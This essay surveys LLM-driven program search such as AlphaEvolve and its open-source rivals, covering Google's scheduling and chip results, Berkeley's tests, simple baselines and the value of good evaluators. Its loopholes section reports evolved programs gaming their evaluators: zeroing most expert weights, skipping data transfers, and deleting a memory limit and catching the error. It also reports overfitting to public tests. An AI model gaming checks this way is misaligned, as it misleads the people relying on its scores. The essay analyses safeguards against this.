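A machine can run out of memory while half of its CPUs are idle. Engineers call those CPUs stranded resources because no other job can use them. If Borg, Google's cluster scheduler, leaves fewer resources stranded, Google can run more jobs on the same machines.

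AlphaEvolve evolved the function that ranks machines for each new job. In simplified notation, it found this rule:

```
c = CPUs the job needs / CPUs free on the machine
m = memory the job needs / memory free on the machine

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

Borg considers other objectives too, but as far as this rule is concerned, the machine with the highest score gets the job. Suppose a job needs 4 CPUs and 8 units of memory, and three machines have room for it:

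| Free CPUs, memory | c | m | c + m | m/c + c/m | Score | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 | 4, 8 |
| 16, 10 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.05 | 3.51 | −4.56 | 12, 2 |
| 5, 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | −3.6 | 1, 2 |

The sum m/c + c/m is smallest, at 2, when the job takes equal shares of the free CPUs and free memory. It grows without limit as the two shares move apart. Since c + m can never exceed 2, a bad mismatch outweighs everything else. The machine with 16 free CPUs scores worst because the job would leave it with 12 CPUs but hardly any memory.

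The other two machines match the job equally well, and c + m then favors the emptier one. A common packing rule called best fit would instead choose the machine with 5 free CPUs, because that would leave the least space unused. Novikov and colleagues describe the evolved rule as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, so it may not suit other data centers.

### From the simulator to the fleet

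The search started from the rule Google was already using. The evaluator ran each candidate in a simulator of the company's data centers, using snapshots of past workloads and capacity. A rule could score well by fitting quirks in those snapshots, so the team tested the winner on recent workloads the search had not used. It beat the old rule again, and Google deployed it across its entire fleet.

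The test on unseen workloads still relied on the simulator, which could have been wrong about real machines, but Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results. On average, the new rule recovers 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. The white paper does not explain how the team estimated what the old rule would have done with the same jobs.

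Borg first determines which machines are available and suitable for a job, and the evolved rule only ranks those. A bad rule could therefore have wasted capacity, but it could not have sent a job to a machine that couldn't run it, so the simulator only had to measure how efficient a rule was. The team also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to choose the machine. They preferred AlphaEvolve's rule because it performed better and because engineers can read a few lines of code, predict what they will do and fix them if something goes wrong.

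### Tiling, a chip circuit and attention code

Another of the four problems involved a kernel, a small program written for a particular chip, that multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini. The kernel divides large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses the size. The evaluator timed each version on real Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Google's AI chips, rather than in a simulator. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, used half of the shapes in the search and kept the other half for testing.

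The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The kernel therefore accounted for roughly 5% of training time (4.3% if "23% faster" means 23% less running time, 5.3% if it means 23% more speed). That small share limits the overall gain, but training Gemini is so expensive that a 1% saving is still worthwhile. The search also took days, compared with months for engineers. As with scheduling, the change was safe by design, because tile sizes affect the speed of a multiplication but not the mathematical operation.

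The chip result is weaker evidence that good scores carry over to use. AlphaEvolve edited the code that describes an arithmetic circuit in the TPU to reduce the circuit's area and power use. It removed some unnecessary bits, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. However, the software that later turns such descriptions into hardware independently made the same improvement. The finished chip would presumably have been as good without AlphaEvolve, though engineers usually benefit from improving a design early.

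In the remaining case, AlphaEvolve worked on attention, the step in which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. It changed code that a compiler had already optimized and that people do not normally edit. The attention kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. Edits could introduce errors, so the evaluator compared each version's output with the original's on random inputs. Random tests can miss rare errors, so human experts had to confirm that the final version was correct for every input. The gains apply to one configuration of one model, and the white paper does not report that Google put the new code into use.

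All these figures come from Google. Outsiders can read the scheduling rule and try it on records from their own data centers, but they would need Google's workloads, simulator and old rule to reproduce the 0.7%. They also cannot measure Gemini's training time. The scheduling result is fairly credible because Google has good reason to be careful about software that runs on its whole fleet. But the white paper presents four engineering successes and no failures, so outsiders cannot tell how often such projects work.

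### Tests by researchers at Berkeley

Cheng, Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have tested the method in public. Their October 2025 paper, *Barbarians at the Gate*, applied OpenEvolve to 11 problems from research on computer systems. Google was one of the group's funders, but many of the algorithms the researchers tried to beat came from published papers. Their December follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In*, compared three open-source systems on ten problems, most of them also in the first paper.

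One of these problems is how to finish a job on rented computers by a deadline at the lowest cost. Cloud companies offer spare machines, called spot instances, for 60% to 90% less than the normal price, but can take them back at any time. A job that moves to another machine loses time while the new one starts up.

The best published method, Uniform Progress, won an outstanding paper award at a leading networking conference in 2024. It compares a job's progress with a steady rate. If a job needs 10 hours of computing and has 20 hours to finish, it should have done 4 hours' work after 8 hours. When the job falls behind, the method takes any spot instance it can get, or a full-price machine if none is available. The job may therefore run on a series of spot instances that each disappear within minutes, and spend much of its time starting up.

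OpenEvolve's best policy tracks how reliable spot instances have recently been. If they have been disappearing quickly and there is time to spare, it waits for a more stable one. If time is short, it moves the job to a full-price machine and keeps it there until the job has caught up. Cheng and colleagues found that this improved average savings by 7% over Uniform Progress, and by up to 16.7% on individual records of availability, without missing a deadline. The search used 30% of the records, so most of the records in the final test had played no part in it. The search took five hours and cost less than $20, not counting the hours or days people spent preparing a problem.

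When the group returned to the problem in December, they ran each system three times for 100 rounds with each of two language models. One of the systems was GEPA, which uses written reflections on earlier attempts to guide its changes. These are the average costs of the resulting policies, where lower is better and Uniform Progress scores 101.7:

| System | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
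| GEPA | 99.1 | 95.7 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 107.2 | 105.0 |
| OpenEvolve | 112.7 | 107.4 |

Only GEPA beat the human method on average. A typical OpenEvolve run produced a policy that cost 6% to 11% more than the published one. OpenEvolve's success in October came in round 389 of 400, so the 100 rounds used here may have been too few, but the comparison still shows that a single good run can mislead.

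The other case comes from running large language models. Some of these models consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. If several busy experts are on the same graphics processor (GPU), the other GPUs have to wait for it. A balancing program copies the busiest experts and rearranges them whenever demand changes. It should spread the load evenly and finish quickly.

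The group compared OpenEvolve's program with two others. An open-source program from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek took about 540 milliseconds, and an unpublished one from a leading AI laboratory took 19.6 milliseconds. OpenEvolve's took 3.7 milliseconds and balanced the load equally well. The search took about five hours, used two of Google's smaller models and cost less than $10.

The new program is fast partly because it assigns experts to GPUs in a zigzag instead of searching for the best place for each one. Suppose eight experts have loads of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and there are four GPUs. Assigning the first four experts from left to right and the other four from right to left gives every GPU a load of 9. Assigning both groups from left to right would give loads of 12, 10, 8 and 6. The laboratory's program used the same zigzag. The language models had probably never seen that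 program, but the idea was already familiar, since children pick teams in much the same way.

In December, a balancing program from ShinkaEvolve took 1.5 milliseconds, 13 times faster than the laboratory's. This saves only 18 milliseconds per rearrangement, so its value depends on how often the experts have to move. The researchers timed the program itself but used a 168-line simulator for the GPUs. Their result is good evidence that the code is faster, but much weaker evidence that a real service would be.

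Judging by the December averages, the best of six pairings of a system and a model beat the human method on eight of the ten problems. Choosing the best pairing after seeing the results overstates how well someone would do if they had to pick one in advance. Both papers also contain internal inconsistencies. The October paper gives the speedup for balancing experts as fivefold in the text and twofold in a table, and the December paper gives the saving on a version of the rental problem with several cloud regions as both 17% and 26%.

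Some of the other results are less impressive than they sound. OpenEvolve reproduced the best published algorithm for ordering database transactions as they arrive, probably because the model's training data described it. It found a much better algorithm for the easier version of the problem, where the whole batch is known in advance, but the researchers knew of no published method for that version, so they compared it with one designed for the harder version. A 12-hour search for a way to compress the numbers inside a language model produced a method that made the model's predictions 14% worse than the baseline did.

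### Loopholes and suitable problems

Cheng and colleagues also saw candidate programs exploit flaws in the evaluators. One program for balancing experts scored well by giving zero weight to 97% of them. Another, meant to send data between clouds cheaply, cut the cost by 90% by not sending some of the data. A third deleted the variable that held a GPU's memory limit, then caught the resulting error and kept running.

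The last two programs could do this because the researchers had let the model rewrite the whole file. The group recommends starting with edits to marked sections only, so that the model can't change the rules of the problem. Google's scheduling project had a similar safeguard, since the evolved function could rank machines but not decide which were suitable. Good scores seem to carry over to use best when people have limited what the program can change, because the evaluator then needs to detect fewer kinds of mistake.

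Variety in the tests also matters. When the researchers scored rental policies on a single pattern of availability, the policies did worse on other patterns. From this and other experience, they concluded that the method needs problems whose solutions are quick and inexpensive to check. A small, separate part of the system, such as a scheduler or load balancer, should also determine the result, because rules that many machines must follow together are much harder to evolve. Other problems are unsuitable because they are hard to check. No program can determine, for every pair of database queries, whether the two always give the same answer, and if each test took hours and cost hundreds of dollars, a search could take years.

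One suggestion for slow tests is to run them in stages, as AlphaEvolve does, starting with a rough cost model and ending with the real system. An error in the rough model could still eliminate a good idea before it reaches a more accurate test.

### Wider use in 2026

Google has continued to use AlphaEvolve on its own systems. In a May 2026 impact report, Novikov and colleagues describe it as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, adds that one of its circuit designs was counterintuitive but so efficient that it went into the chip. The report does not state how much area or power the design saved, or whether it is related to the earlier one that other tools had also found.

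Spanner, Google's database, regularly merges and rewrites stored data, so it writes more to disk than users send it. According to the report, AlphaEvolve improved the rules for merging and reduced the ratio of data written to data received by 20%. It also provided ideas for compiler optimizations that reduced the storage space software takes up by nearly 9%.

Another project involved a chip's cache, a small, fast memory that must discard old data to make room for new data. The report says AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what to discard, a task that had previously taken people months. *ArchAgent v2* (2026) describes a similar project in more detail. Programs ran 0.9% faster than with the best earlier rules on a heavily studied set of tests for single processors, and 5.3% faster on public records of Google workloads on several processors. According to *ArchAgent* (2026),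 the search began with Mockingjay, an existing set of rules designed by people. These gains were measured in a simulator, so a physical chip could behave differently, but outsiders can examine them more easily than Google's internal results because the workload records are public.

Other companies can now use AlphaEvolve. Google Cloud opened a private preview in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and released the system to all its customers in July 2026 (Beyer, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, 2026). Customers still supply the starting program and the scoring method, and in the examples in Google's tutorial they also run the candidate programs on their own computers.

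The May report lists several early customers. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest AI models and improved the model's quality. Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry, made its models of the forces between atoms about four times faster. The advertising company WPP improved the accuracy of its models by 10% over versions its staff had tuned by hand. The report also covers work in biology, power grids and quantum circuits.

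FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4% over a heavily optimized solution, saving more than 15,000 kilometers a year. If the percentage refers to distance, the original routes totaled roughly 145,000 kilometers a year. That is a useful saving for a modest operation, but it doesn't show how well the system would do on a national delivery network.

InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, points out that all the performance figures in the July announcement come from Google or from customers quoted on its blog, with no independent benchmarks. The customer results are also a poor guide to how often the system helps, since a company that gained nothing would probably not be included.

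### Does optimization count as science?

Novikov and colleagues separate "scientific applications", such as matrix multiplication and kissing numbers, from their work on Google's computers. This matches a common view that science produces knowledge and engineering produces things that work. The scheduling rule is extremely useful to Google, but we learn little from it about scheduling elsewhere, whereas anyone can use a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices.

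The division is less clear in computer science. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the main contribution of more than a third of papers at leading computer systems conferences is an algorithm that improves performance. Researchers in the field would normally consider an improvement on Uniform Progress publishable, whether a person or a program found it. The evolved policy also contains an idea that people can reuse, that declining a cheap machine can save money. In another case study, on repairing faulty network measurements, the system's attempts helped the researchers design a better algorithm by hand.

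But an algorithm is only part of a research project. The Berkeley group divides the work into five stages: formulating the problem, building a way to evaluate solutions, designing a solution, testing it and writing the paper. Program search automates only the design and testing. In a survey, 31 doctoral students reported spending about 40% of their research time on those two stages.

If this kind of optimization counts as science, it supports the science-first reading by adding a large area of research in which AI can already do the discovery step for a few dollars. But the same system improved delivery routes and advertising models at about the same time, which would suggest that AI is taking over parts of science alongside parts of ordinary business, rather than before them. If optimization doesn't count, the evidence for automated science comes mostly from mathematics, and the infrastructure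 results show that narrow systems can do valuable engineering.

If program search works because candidates are quick to check, how a problem is labeled hardly matters. A computer can score the scheduling rule, the rental policy and the delivery routes thousands of times. But the engineering cases show that quick checking can depend on a lot of earlier work. Google could test a scheduling rule quickly because it already had a simulator and detailed records of its fleet, and the Berkeley group reused a simulator from the paper whose method it was trying to beat. A field without such tools would have to build them first.

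Google's customer list gives some support to the general-ability reading. Erdil and Barnett predicted that companies would direct AI toward ordinary work because such work is worth more in total than research, and Google's customers have used AlphaEvolve for logistics, finance and marketing. However, tuning a routing program or a large AI model is specialist work, much closer to research and development than to the ordinary jobs that make up most of the labor market.

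## What does the work: the model, the search or the human setup?

On the science-first reading, the results come mainly from the search loop. On the general-ability reading, they come mainly from the language model, and on the cheap-checking reading, from the evaluator that people build. Several groups have tested these claims by changing one part of a system and keeping the rest the same.

### Removing parts of AlphaEvolve

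Novikov and colleagues ran ablations, tests that switch off one part of a system to see how much worse it does. They tried five reduced versions of AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication:

- No evolution: the model saw the same starting program every time, so it could never build on an earlier improvement.
- No context: the prompt left out the background information about the problem.
- Small model only: a single small model wrote all the programs.
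- No full-file evolution: AlphaEvolve could rewrite only the part of the solver that measures the error.
- No evolved instructions: the model no longer helped to write its own prompts.

On kissing numbers, the researchers removed only evolution and context. They ran every version three times and averaged the results over several problem sizes. Each removal made the results clearly worse on both tasks.

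These tests suggest that the model, the search and the human setup all contribute. The small model did worse, which favors explaining the results by the model's general ability, but so did the version without evolution. Humans supply some of the context. The white paper shows the results only as curves of a combined score, so readers can't tell how much each part changed the number of multiplications or balls.

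The test without evolution also uses a weak baseline, which is starting over each time. It shows that building on earlier programs works better than that, but not that AlphaEvolve needs its elaborate database of programs to do so. Every version used the same evaluator, so the ablations can't show how much the formulation contributed.

### Simple methods on the same budget

Yonatan Gideoni, Sebastian Risi and Yarin Gal ran a stricter test in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two baselines, each short enough to fit in one file.

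The simpler baseline, independent sampling, sends the model the same prompt up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program. The other, sequential sampling, starts with 20 programs. To generate each new program, it shows the model three programs chosen at random from those that ran successfully in the previous round, along with their scores. It starts over after ten rounds. Neither baseline favors high-scoring programs when choosing what to show the model, so both lack the selection step that defines an evolutionary algorithm.

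The researchers used nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper and allowed each method $20 of model use per problem. All methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained little expert knowledge. The training data of these models ended in January 2025, before AlphaEvolve's results came out, so the models could not have memorized them. The researchers also adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favor. These are the results on five of the problems:

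| Problem | Better if | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve (published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Minimum overlap | lower | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences | higher | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |
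| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |

All the methods reached the same value on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost on five, while sequential sampling won four and lost three. So the simple methods were about as good as the complex one, but not clearly better. They were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem instead of about ten, because many of their samples could run at the same time.

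The pattern held in other fields. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems, where each method could write 50 programs. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for machine learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions. For these competitions, the researchers had to add a debugging step that returned error messages to the model, because its first attempts almost never ran. Feedback can therefore be essential even when a system doesn't need an elaborate way of choosing parent programs.

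The comparison on the mathematical problems is seriously limited because the researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each, so luck may have decided some of the results. Running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem, which ruled out repeated runs. The researchers also could not test AlphaEvolve, which was not public. AlphaEvolve found 593 balls in the kissing problem, while the baselines found 438. The search loop may not explain this gap, because AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, but the study does not show that simple sampling could close it.

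Gideoni and colleagues think their conclusion would also hold for larger budgets. They cite a May 2026 study by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment looking for proofs of open mathematical statements. In that study, a very simple pipeline was also competitive with AlphaEvolve, but it wasn't tested on the problems that made AlphaEvolve famous.

### Better hints and better formulations

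The same study measured the effect of hints. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published value in all three runs with its default prompt, which contains expert advice on circle packing, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. Six runs are too few for a precise estimate, but the result fits that of Georgiev and colleagues, who also did much better with expert advice.

ShinkaEvolve's hints made the baselines worse. The score for independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and the score for sequential sampling fell from 2.6359 to 2.621. The researchers suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes that their own system tended to make. But in an earlier version of the study, independent sampling reached ShinkaEvolve's best value within 1,000 samples when the researchers gave it an exact routine for computing the best radii. If two systems are given different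 prompts, some of the difference in their results may therefore come from the prompts.

Changing the formulation had a larger effect. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function *f* and its Fourier transform, which describes *f* as a mixture of waves. Each has a distance from zero beyond which it is never negative, and the problem is to find how small the product of these two distances can be, under certain conditions on *f*. Any function that meets the conditions gives an upper bound.

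Earlier mathematicians looked for such a function in the family

```
f(x) = [α0·H0(z) + α1·H4(z) + α2·H8(z) + ...] · exp(−πx²),   z = √(2π)·x
```

where each H is a Hermite polynomial, a standard type of polynomial, and the coefficients α are chosen so that *f*(0) = 0. Functions in this family are their own Fourier transforms, so there is only one distance to measure. The mathematicians used the first four coefficients, set the rest to zero and got a bound of 0.3523. Novikov and colleagues kept this formulation, and AlphaEvolve lowered the bound to 0.3521. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached the same value.

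Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight coefficients instead of four and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the bound by 0.0039, roughly 20 times as much as searching within the old one had. The larger family contains every function in the smaller one, so its best bound must be at least as low. The methods had probably already found the best function with four coefficients, so further searching there would not have helped.

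The researchers also made some formulations worse on purpose. In the minimum overlap problem, they limited functions to ten steps, and all methods ended at 0.3824 instead of about 0.381. In the circle problem, they capped the radii at 0.1, although good packings use circles of up to about 0.13. All methods again reached the same value, which the paper gives as 2.514. This is probably a misprint for 2.541, since a five-by-five grid with a small circle in one gap already scores 2.541.

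These experiments show that a problem's formulation can limit how good a result any search finds. Searches may still differ within that limit, and on most of the nine original problems the methods ended at different values.

People also decide how carefully the evaluator measures a candidate. In another experiment, the systems evolved scaffolds, the software that prompts a language model and processes its answers, for a high-school mathematics contest. The evaluator tested each scaffold three times on only 30 questions, so the scores depended a lot on chance. The search partly selected lucky scaffolds, and the winners lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on new questions. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer worked better than any of the winning scaffolds. Improving the evaluator helped more than replacing the search.

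### What happens during a search

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 complete runs for *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, because a final score does not show how a search reached it. They used four systems (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX) and five language models. Each run had 100 rounds on one of 16 tasks, six from mathematics and ten from programming contests.

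The winning program was typically only six edits away from the starting program in mathematics and four in the contests. Most of the other programs were on branches that didn't lead to the winner. Some waste is normal in a search, because nobody knows in advance which branch will succeed.

The systems also often restored code they had deleted. In a typical run, about 30% of added lines repeated lines removed earlier in the same line of descent. One run changed its cooling-rate setting from 0.99992 to 0.99988, changed it back a few rounds later, and then repeated the cycle. According to an appendix, the 30% includes changes to comments or spacing and lines that differ from the deleted ones only in their numbers, although the paper's main text describes the restored lines as identical. Trying an old setting in a new program can also be sensible, so the share of wasted work is probably below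 30%.

Changing numerical settings was the most common kind of edit. To test whether this required the language model, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and tuned their settings with Bayesian optimization. This standard technique fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose which values to try next. It typically adjusted six settings per program and had 24 tries.

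Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. For 15 of them, the researchers also compared the tuned score with the original run's final best score, and the tuned program matched or beat it in 13 cases. The biggest difference was on the Heilbronn triangle problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. The full run scored 0.521, while a tuned program from the middle of the same run scored 0.886.

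In these mathematical runs, the language model's most useful contribution was probably the overall method a program used. Conventional software could have done much of the later tuning with a couple of dozen tests, though the researchers also asked a language model to pick the constants and suggest a range for each.

The edits support the same conclusion. Adding a software library, making the code more efficient or replacing the core algorithm improved the score more often than other edits, although these changes were much rarer than tuning. A language model sorted the edits into types. Its labels mostly matched a human checker's, but they were unreliable for edits that added a library, the type that seemed to help most.

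Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether breakthroughs depended on a single lucky reply. They took 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and sent the same prompt to a model ten more times. The replies almost never contained the same program, but they typically recovered about 76% of the original score. A prompt that includes good earlier programs therefore preserves much of the progress. But 76% of the score is far too low for a mathematical record that depends on the fourth decimal place.

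In the programming contests, the systems could see their scores on public tests, but the official results depended on hidden ones. Some programs overfitted, improving on the public tests but getting worse on the hidden ones. The main text reports that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems scored, but the counts in the appendix show that three did: EvoX on 3 of 8, OpenEvolve on 3 of 9 and ShinkaEvolve on 2 of 6. Some of the losses were tiny, but on one problem ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 rating points while OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

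All of this evidence comes from runs of 100 rounds. AlphaEvolve uses thousands of samples, and a longer search may find new methods after the early gains stop.

### Training the model during the search

In the systems described so far, the language model never changes. It does better later in a run only because its prompts contain better programs. ThetaEvolve and a newer system, TTT-Discover, also train the model while it works on the problem.

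*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes TTT-Discover, which uses reinforcement learning to adjust the model after each batch of attempts, making successful kinds of attempt more likely. It trains the model only on the problem the user wants to solve, because a single excellent solution is enough. The developers report new records on almost all the problems they tried, using a freely available model. TTT-Discover also did better than ThetaEvolve with the same model and amount of computing.

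It is unclear how much of this success comes from the training. According to *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), TTT-Discover makes 25,600 attempts over about 50 training steps, but its developers did not compare it with an untrained model given the same computing. ShinkaEvolve struggled against that kind of baseline. In the code-generation tests in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, which used only 320 attempts, results were best after one or two training steps and got worse with more. TTT-Discover had a different goal, finding a single record-setting result, so these tests don't refute it.

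The results do show a benefit from a stronger model. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists TTT-Discover's scores with two open models, Qwen3-8B, with about 8 billion adjustable numbers, and gpt-oss-120b, with about 120 billion. On the minimum overlap problem, where lower scores are better, the small model reached 0.380932, just short of the old human record of 0.380927. The large one reached 0.380876 and beat AlphaEvolve's 0.380924. The large model also did better than the small one on the two problems about sums of random numbers, though its 0.9591 on the flat-block problem fell short of AlphaEvolve's 0.961.

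Neither model was among the strongest available, so these results partly support both sides. More capable models find better solutions, but specialized training can take a fairly weak one to the edge of what mathematicians know. This training can also run on modest hardware. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a single GPU for about 32 hours. The resulting system matched TTT-Discover's best packing of 26 circles, but on minimum overlap it reached only about 0.382, worse than the old human record.

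Training doesn't remove the need for human preparation. *CURIO* (2026) also trains the model during the search, but its prompt for the minimum overlap problem gives the best published bound, 0.38092, and a target of 0.38080. Its prompts for the problems about sums contain the exact scoring code.

### Leaving part of the work to classical optimization

A language model that writes a complete search program must work out at once how to find a good starting point, how to improve it and how to escape when the search gets stuck. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) divides up this task. The model writes three separate functions, which generate an arrangement, improve it and disturb it. An ordinary program combines them using basin-hopping, a method from the 1990s.

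The program generates several starting arrangements, improves each and keeps the best. It then repeatedly disturbs that arrangement, improves the result and accepts it if it is at least as good. The disturbances start large, which can move the search to a different kind of arrangement, and then shrink to refine the current one. This cycle repeats several times.

The main test was to fit 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. The table gives the side length of the outer hexagon, where the small ones have sides of length 1:

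| Method | Side length |
|---|---|
| Best human packing | 3.9434 |
| AlphaEvolve | 3.9301 |
| GigaEvo, an open-source evolutionary system | 3.9296 |
| Conventional solvers without a language model | 3.9249 |
| ImprovEvolve | 3.9245 |

ImprovEvolve is built on GigaEvo, so comparing the two shows what the division of labor added. In three runs of each, ImprovEvolve did better, averaging 3.9261 to GigaEvo's 3.9309, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It also did better on the flat-block problem, but three runs are barely enough to establish that.

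Timo Berthold and colleagues described the packing as a set of equations and inequalities and gave it to conventional optimization software, which beat AlphaEvolve by a clear margin. Once people had found a suitable formulation, they didn't need a language model to break AlphaEvolve's record. ImprovEvolve's further gain was only 0.0004.

Human experts could still improve the evolved programs. Kravatskiy and colleagues made three small changes, such as using a different standard optimizer, and got new best packings of 17 and 23 hexagons. In the flat-block problem, an expert realized that the search needed a much finer function than AlphaEvolve's, which had 50,000 steps. The edited program started from AlphaEvolve's function, went up to 1.6 million steps and raised the record from 0.96102 to 0.96258.

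Language models did less well as editors. Gemini 3 Pro suggested changes to the hexagon program that sounded reasonable but worsened the best result from 3.9245 to 3.9270. Gemini 3.1 Pro's changes to a program for spreading points over a sphere also slightly reduced its average gain. Both models edited the program without first testing different versions of it. The researchers think a system that could test its own edits would do better.

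They also explain why some discoveries may be out of reach for this kind of search. With the original article to work from, Gemini 3 Pro needed about 20 exchanges to reproduce an earlier arrangement of 592 balls in the kissing problem. Unfinished versions of the program placed fewer than 100 balls, a score so low that an evolutionary search would probably have discarded the idea long before it worked.

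### Ten records for $28

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) tests how little machinery program search needs. The system has about 400 lines of code and runs on a home computer. It keeps only the current best program, and in each round it asks the language model Claude Fable 5.1 for a complete replacement. The prompt includes the current program, its results and the last 12 ideas tried.

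Sander applied the system to 12 versions of the problem of packing circles into a square. In 15 rounds overnight, for $27.72, it beat the listed records for ten of them by 2.4% to 5.4%. Those ten versions had from 101 to 114 circles. Packomania, a website that has collected such records since 1998, accepted the new packings.

The starting program had already beaten all ten records before Sander spent anything on the language model, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that a good model needs hardly any search machinery. The program ran a standard optimizer from many starting points and solved a linear program for the radii. It accounted for at least three-quarters of the total gain over the old records. The paper does not specify who wrote the program, and an AI assistant helped with other parts of the project, so a person may not deserve all the credit.

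The old records were also weak. The record for 101 circles was 5.164, while the record for 102 was 5.055. Adding a tiny circle in a gap turns a packing of 101 circles into one of 102, so the record for 102 should never have been lower than the record for 101. For 26 and 32 circles, Sander's system could not beat the existing records.

The language model did contribute to the improvement. The sum of the scores for all 12 versions rose from 59.39 to 59.98, and some of the ideas behind the gain, such as starting from a hexagonal pattern, were sensible changes of method. Nearly all of the gain came in the first five rounds, which cost about $5. The later rounds cost another $23 and raised the total by only 0.02.

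### How far the credit can be divided

The strongest evidence is about the search loop. These systems clearly need some way to produce and test many candidates, and letting the model see earlier programs usually helps. But at budgets of around $20, elaborate rules for choosing which earlier programs to build on have shown little advantage over choosing at random. This fits the view that easy checking explains the results, since very different methods did about equally well with the same evaluator. Nobody has published such a comparison at AlphaEvolve's scale, where the database of earlier programs may matter more.

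A good language model contributes a lot even without a search loop. Independent samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro matched AlphaEvolve's published results on two of the nine problems, and larger models did better in both the ablations and the training experiments. This supports the view that the model's general ability matters. However, existing optimization software beat AlphaEvolve at packing hexagons, so a broad model isn't always necessary.

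In a direct comparison on the uncertainty inequality, human formulation produced the largest gain. But this was one problem, and the researchers knew before they started that its formulation was restrictive. Estimating the effect of formulation properly would require experts to reformulate a representative set of problems, including some where they expected no benefit.

No study can assign each part a fixed share of the credit, because the parts depend on each other. A stronger model may need fewer hints, and a better formulation of the problem may let a weaker model succeed. Still, the evidence indicates that AlphaEvolve's users did more than tell it what to look for. They also influenced which answers it could find, sometimes more than the search did.

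### Automating the formulation

Some program-search systems already automate part of the human setup. AlphaEvolve can evolve part of its own instructions, and EvoX changes its search strategy during a run. Pelleriti and colleagues list other systems that evolve the space of solutions itself. Ordinary evolved programs can also represent a problem in different ways. In the circle problem, a program can use a grid, a hexagonal pattern or random positions, as long as it returns 26 valid circles.

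The evaluator limits this freedom. If a program may return only four coefficients, the search can't find a better solution with eight. Gideoni and colleagues note that people typically design the search space, the background knowledge and the evaluation, and people did so in their experiments too. In *ImprovEvolve*, the researchers decided to divide the program into three functions. No system in the experiments described here replaced its evaluator with a better formulation of the same problem.

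Such a system would have to make sure it was still solving the same problem. The eight-coefficient version was valid because mathematicians had proved that every function in the family satisfies the required conditions. If a system could change its evaluator freely, it could also get a higher score by dropping a condition, and the mistake would not show in the score.

One solution would be to let the system change everything except a final check written by people. For the uncertainty inequality, this check could accept any function, verify the conditions and measure the two distances. The system could then try four coefficients, eight or a different family of functions. This seems feasible in much of mathematics, where problems are already precisely defined. However, checking an arbitrary function exactly may be harder than checking a list of coefficients. Someone would still have to decide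 which problem is worth solving and, in many sciences, what counts as a solution.

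## How much of science has a cheap and trustworthy score?

Program search only works in the parts of science where someone can write a good evaluator. When DeepMind's researchers announced AlphaEvolve, they said it suits any problem whose solution can be "described as an algorithm, and automatically verified" (Halfacree, *Google's DeepMind Announces AlphaEvolve, an LLM-Based AI Agent for the Hard Problems*). They hoped it would transform drug discovery and materials science, where researchers usually have to verify ideas in a laboratory.

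### What an evaluator must supply

An evaluator has to be fast and cheap because a search needs many tests. At one second per test, one computer can score 10,000 candidates in under three hours. If each test takes three weeks and a laboratory can run 100 at once, the same search takes almost six years.

Noise makes this worse. Suppose measurements of the same candidate typically vary by σ, and two candidates truly differ by *d*. If a researcher measures each candidate *n* times, chance alone will typically make the two averages differ by about σ√(2/*n*). For the true difference to be twice that size, *n* must be 8σ²/*d*². If the noise is five times as large as the difference, each candidate needs 200 measurements. A computer can repeat a one-second test 200 times in a few minutes, but few laboratories could repeat an experiment that often.

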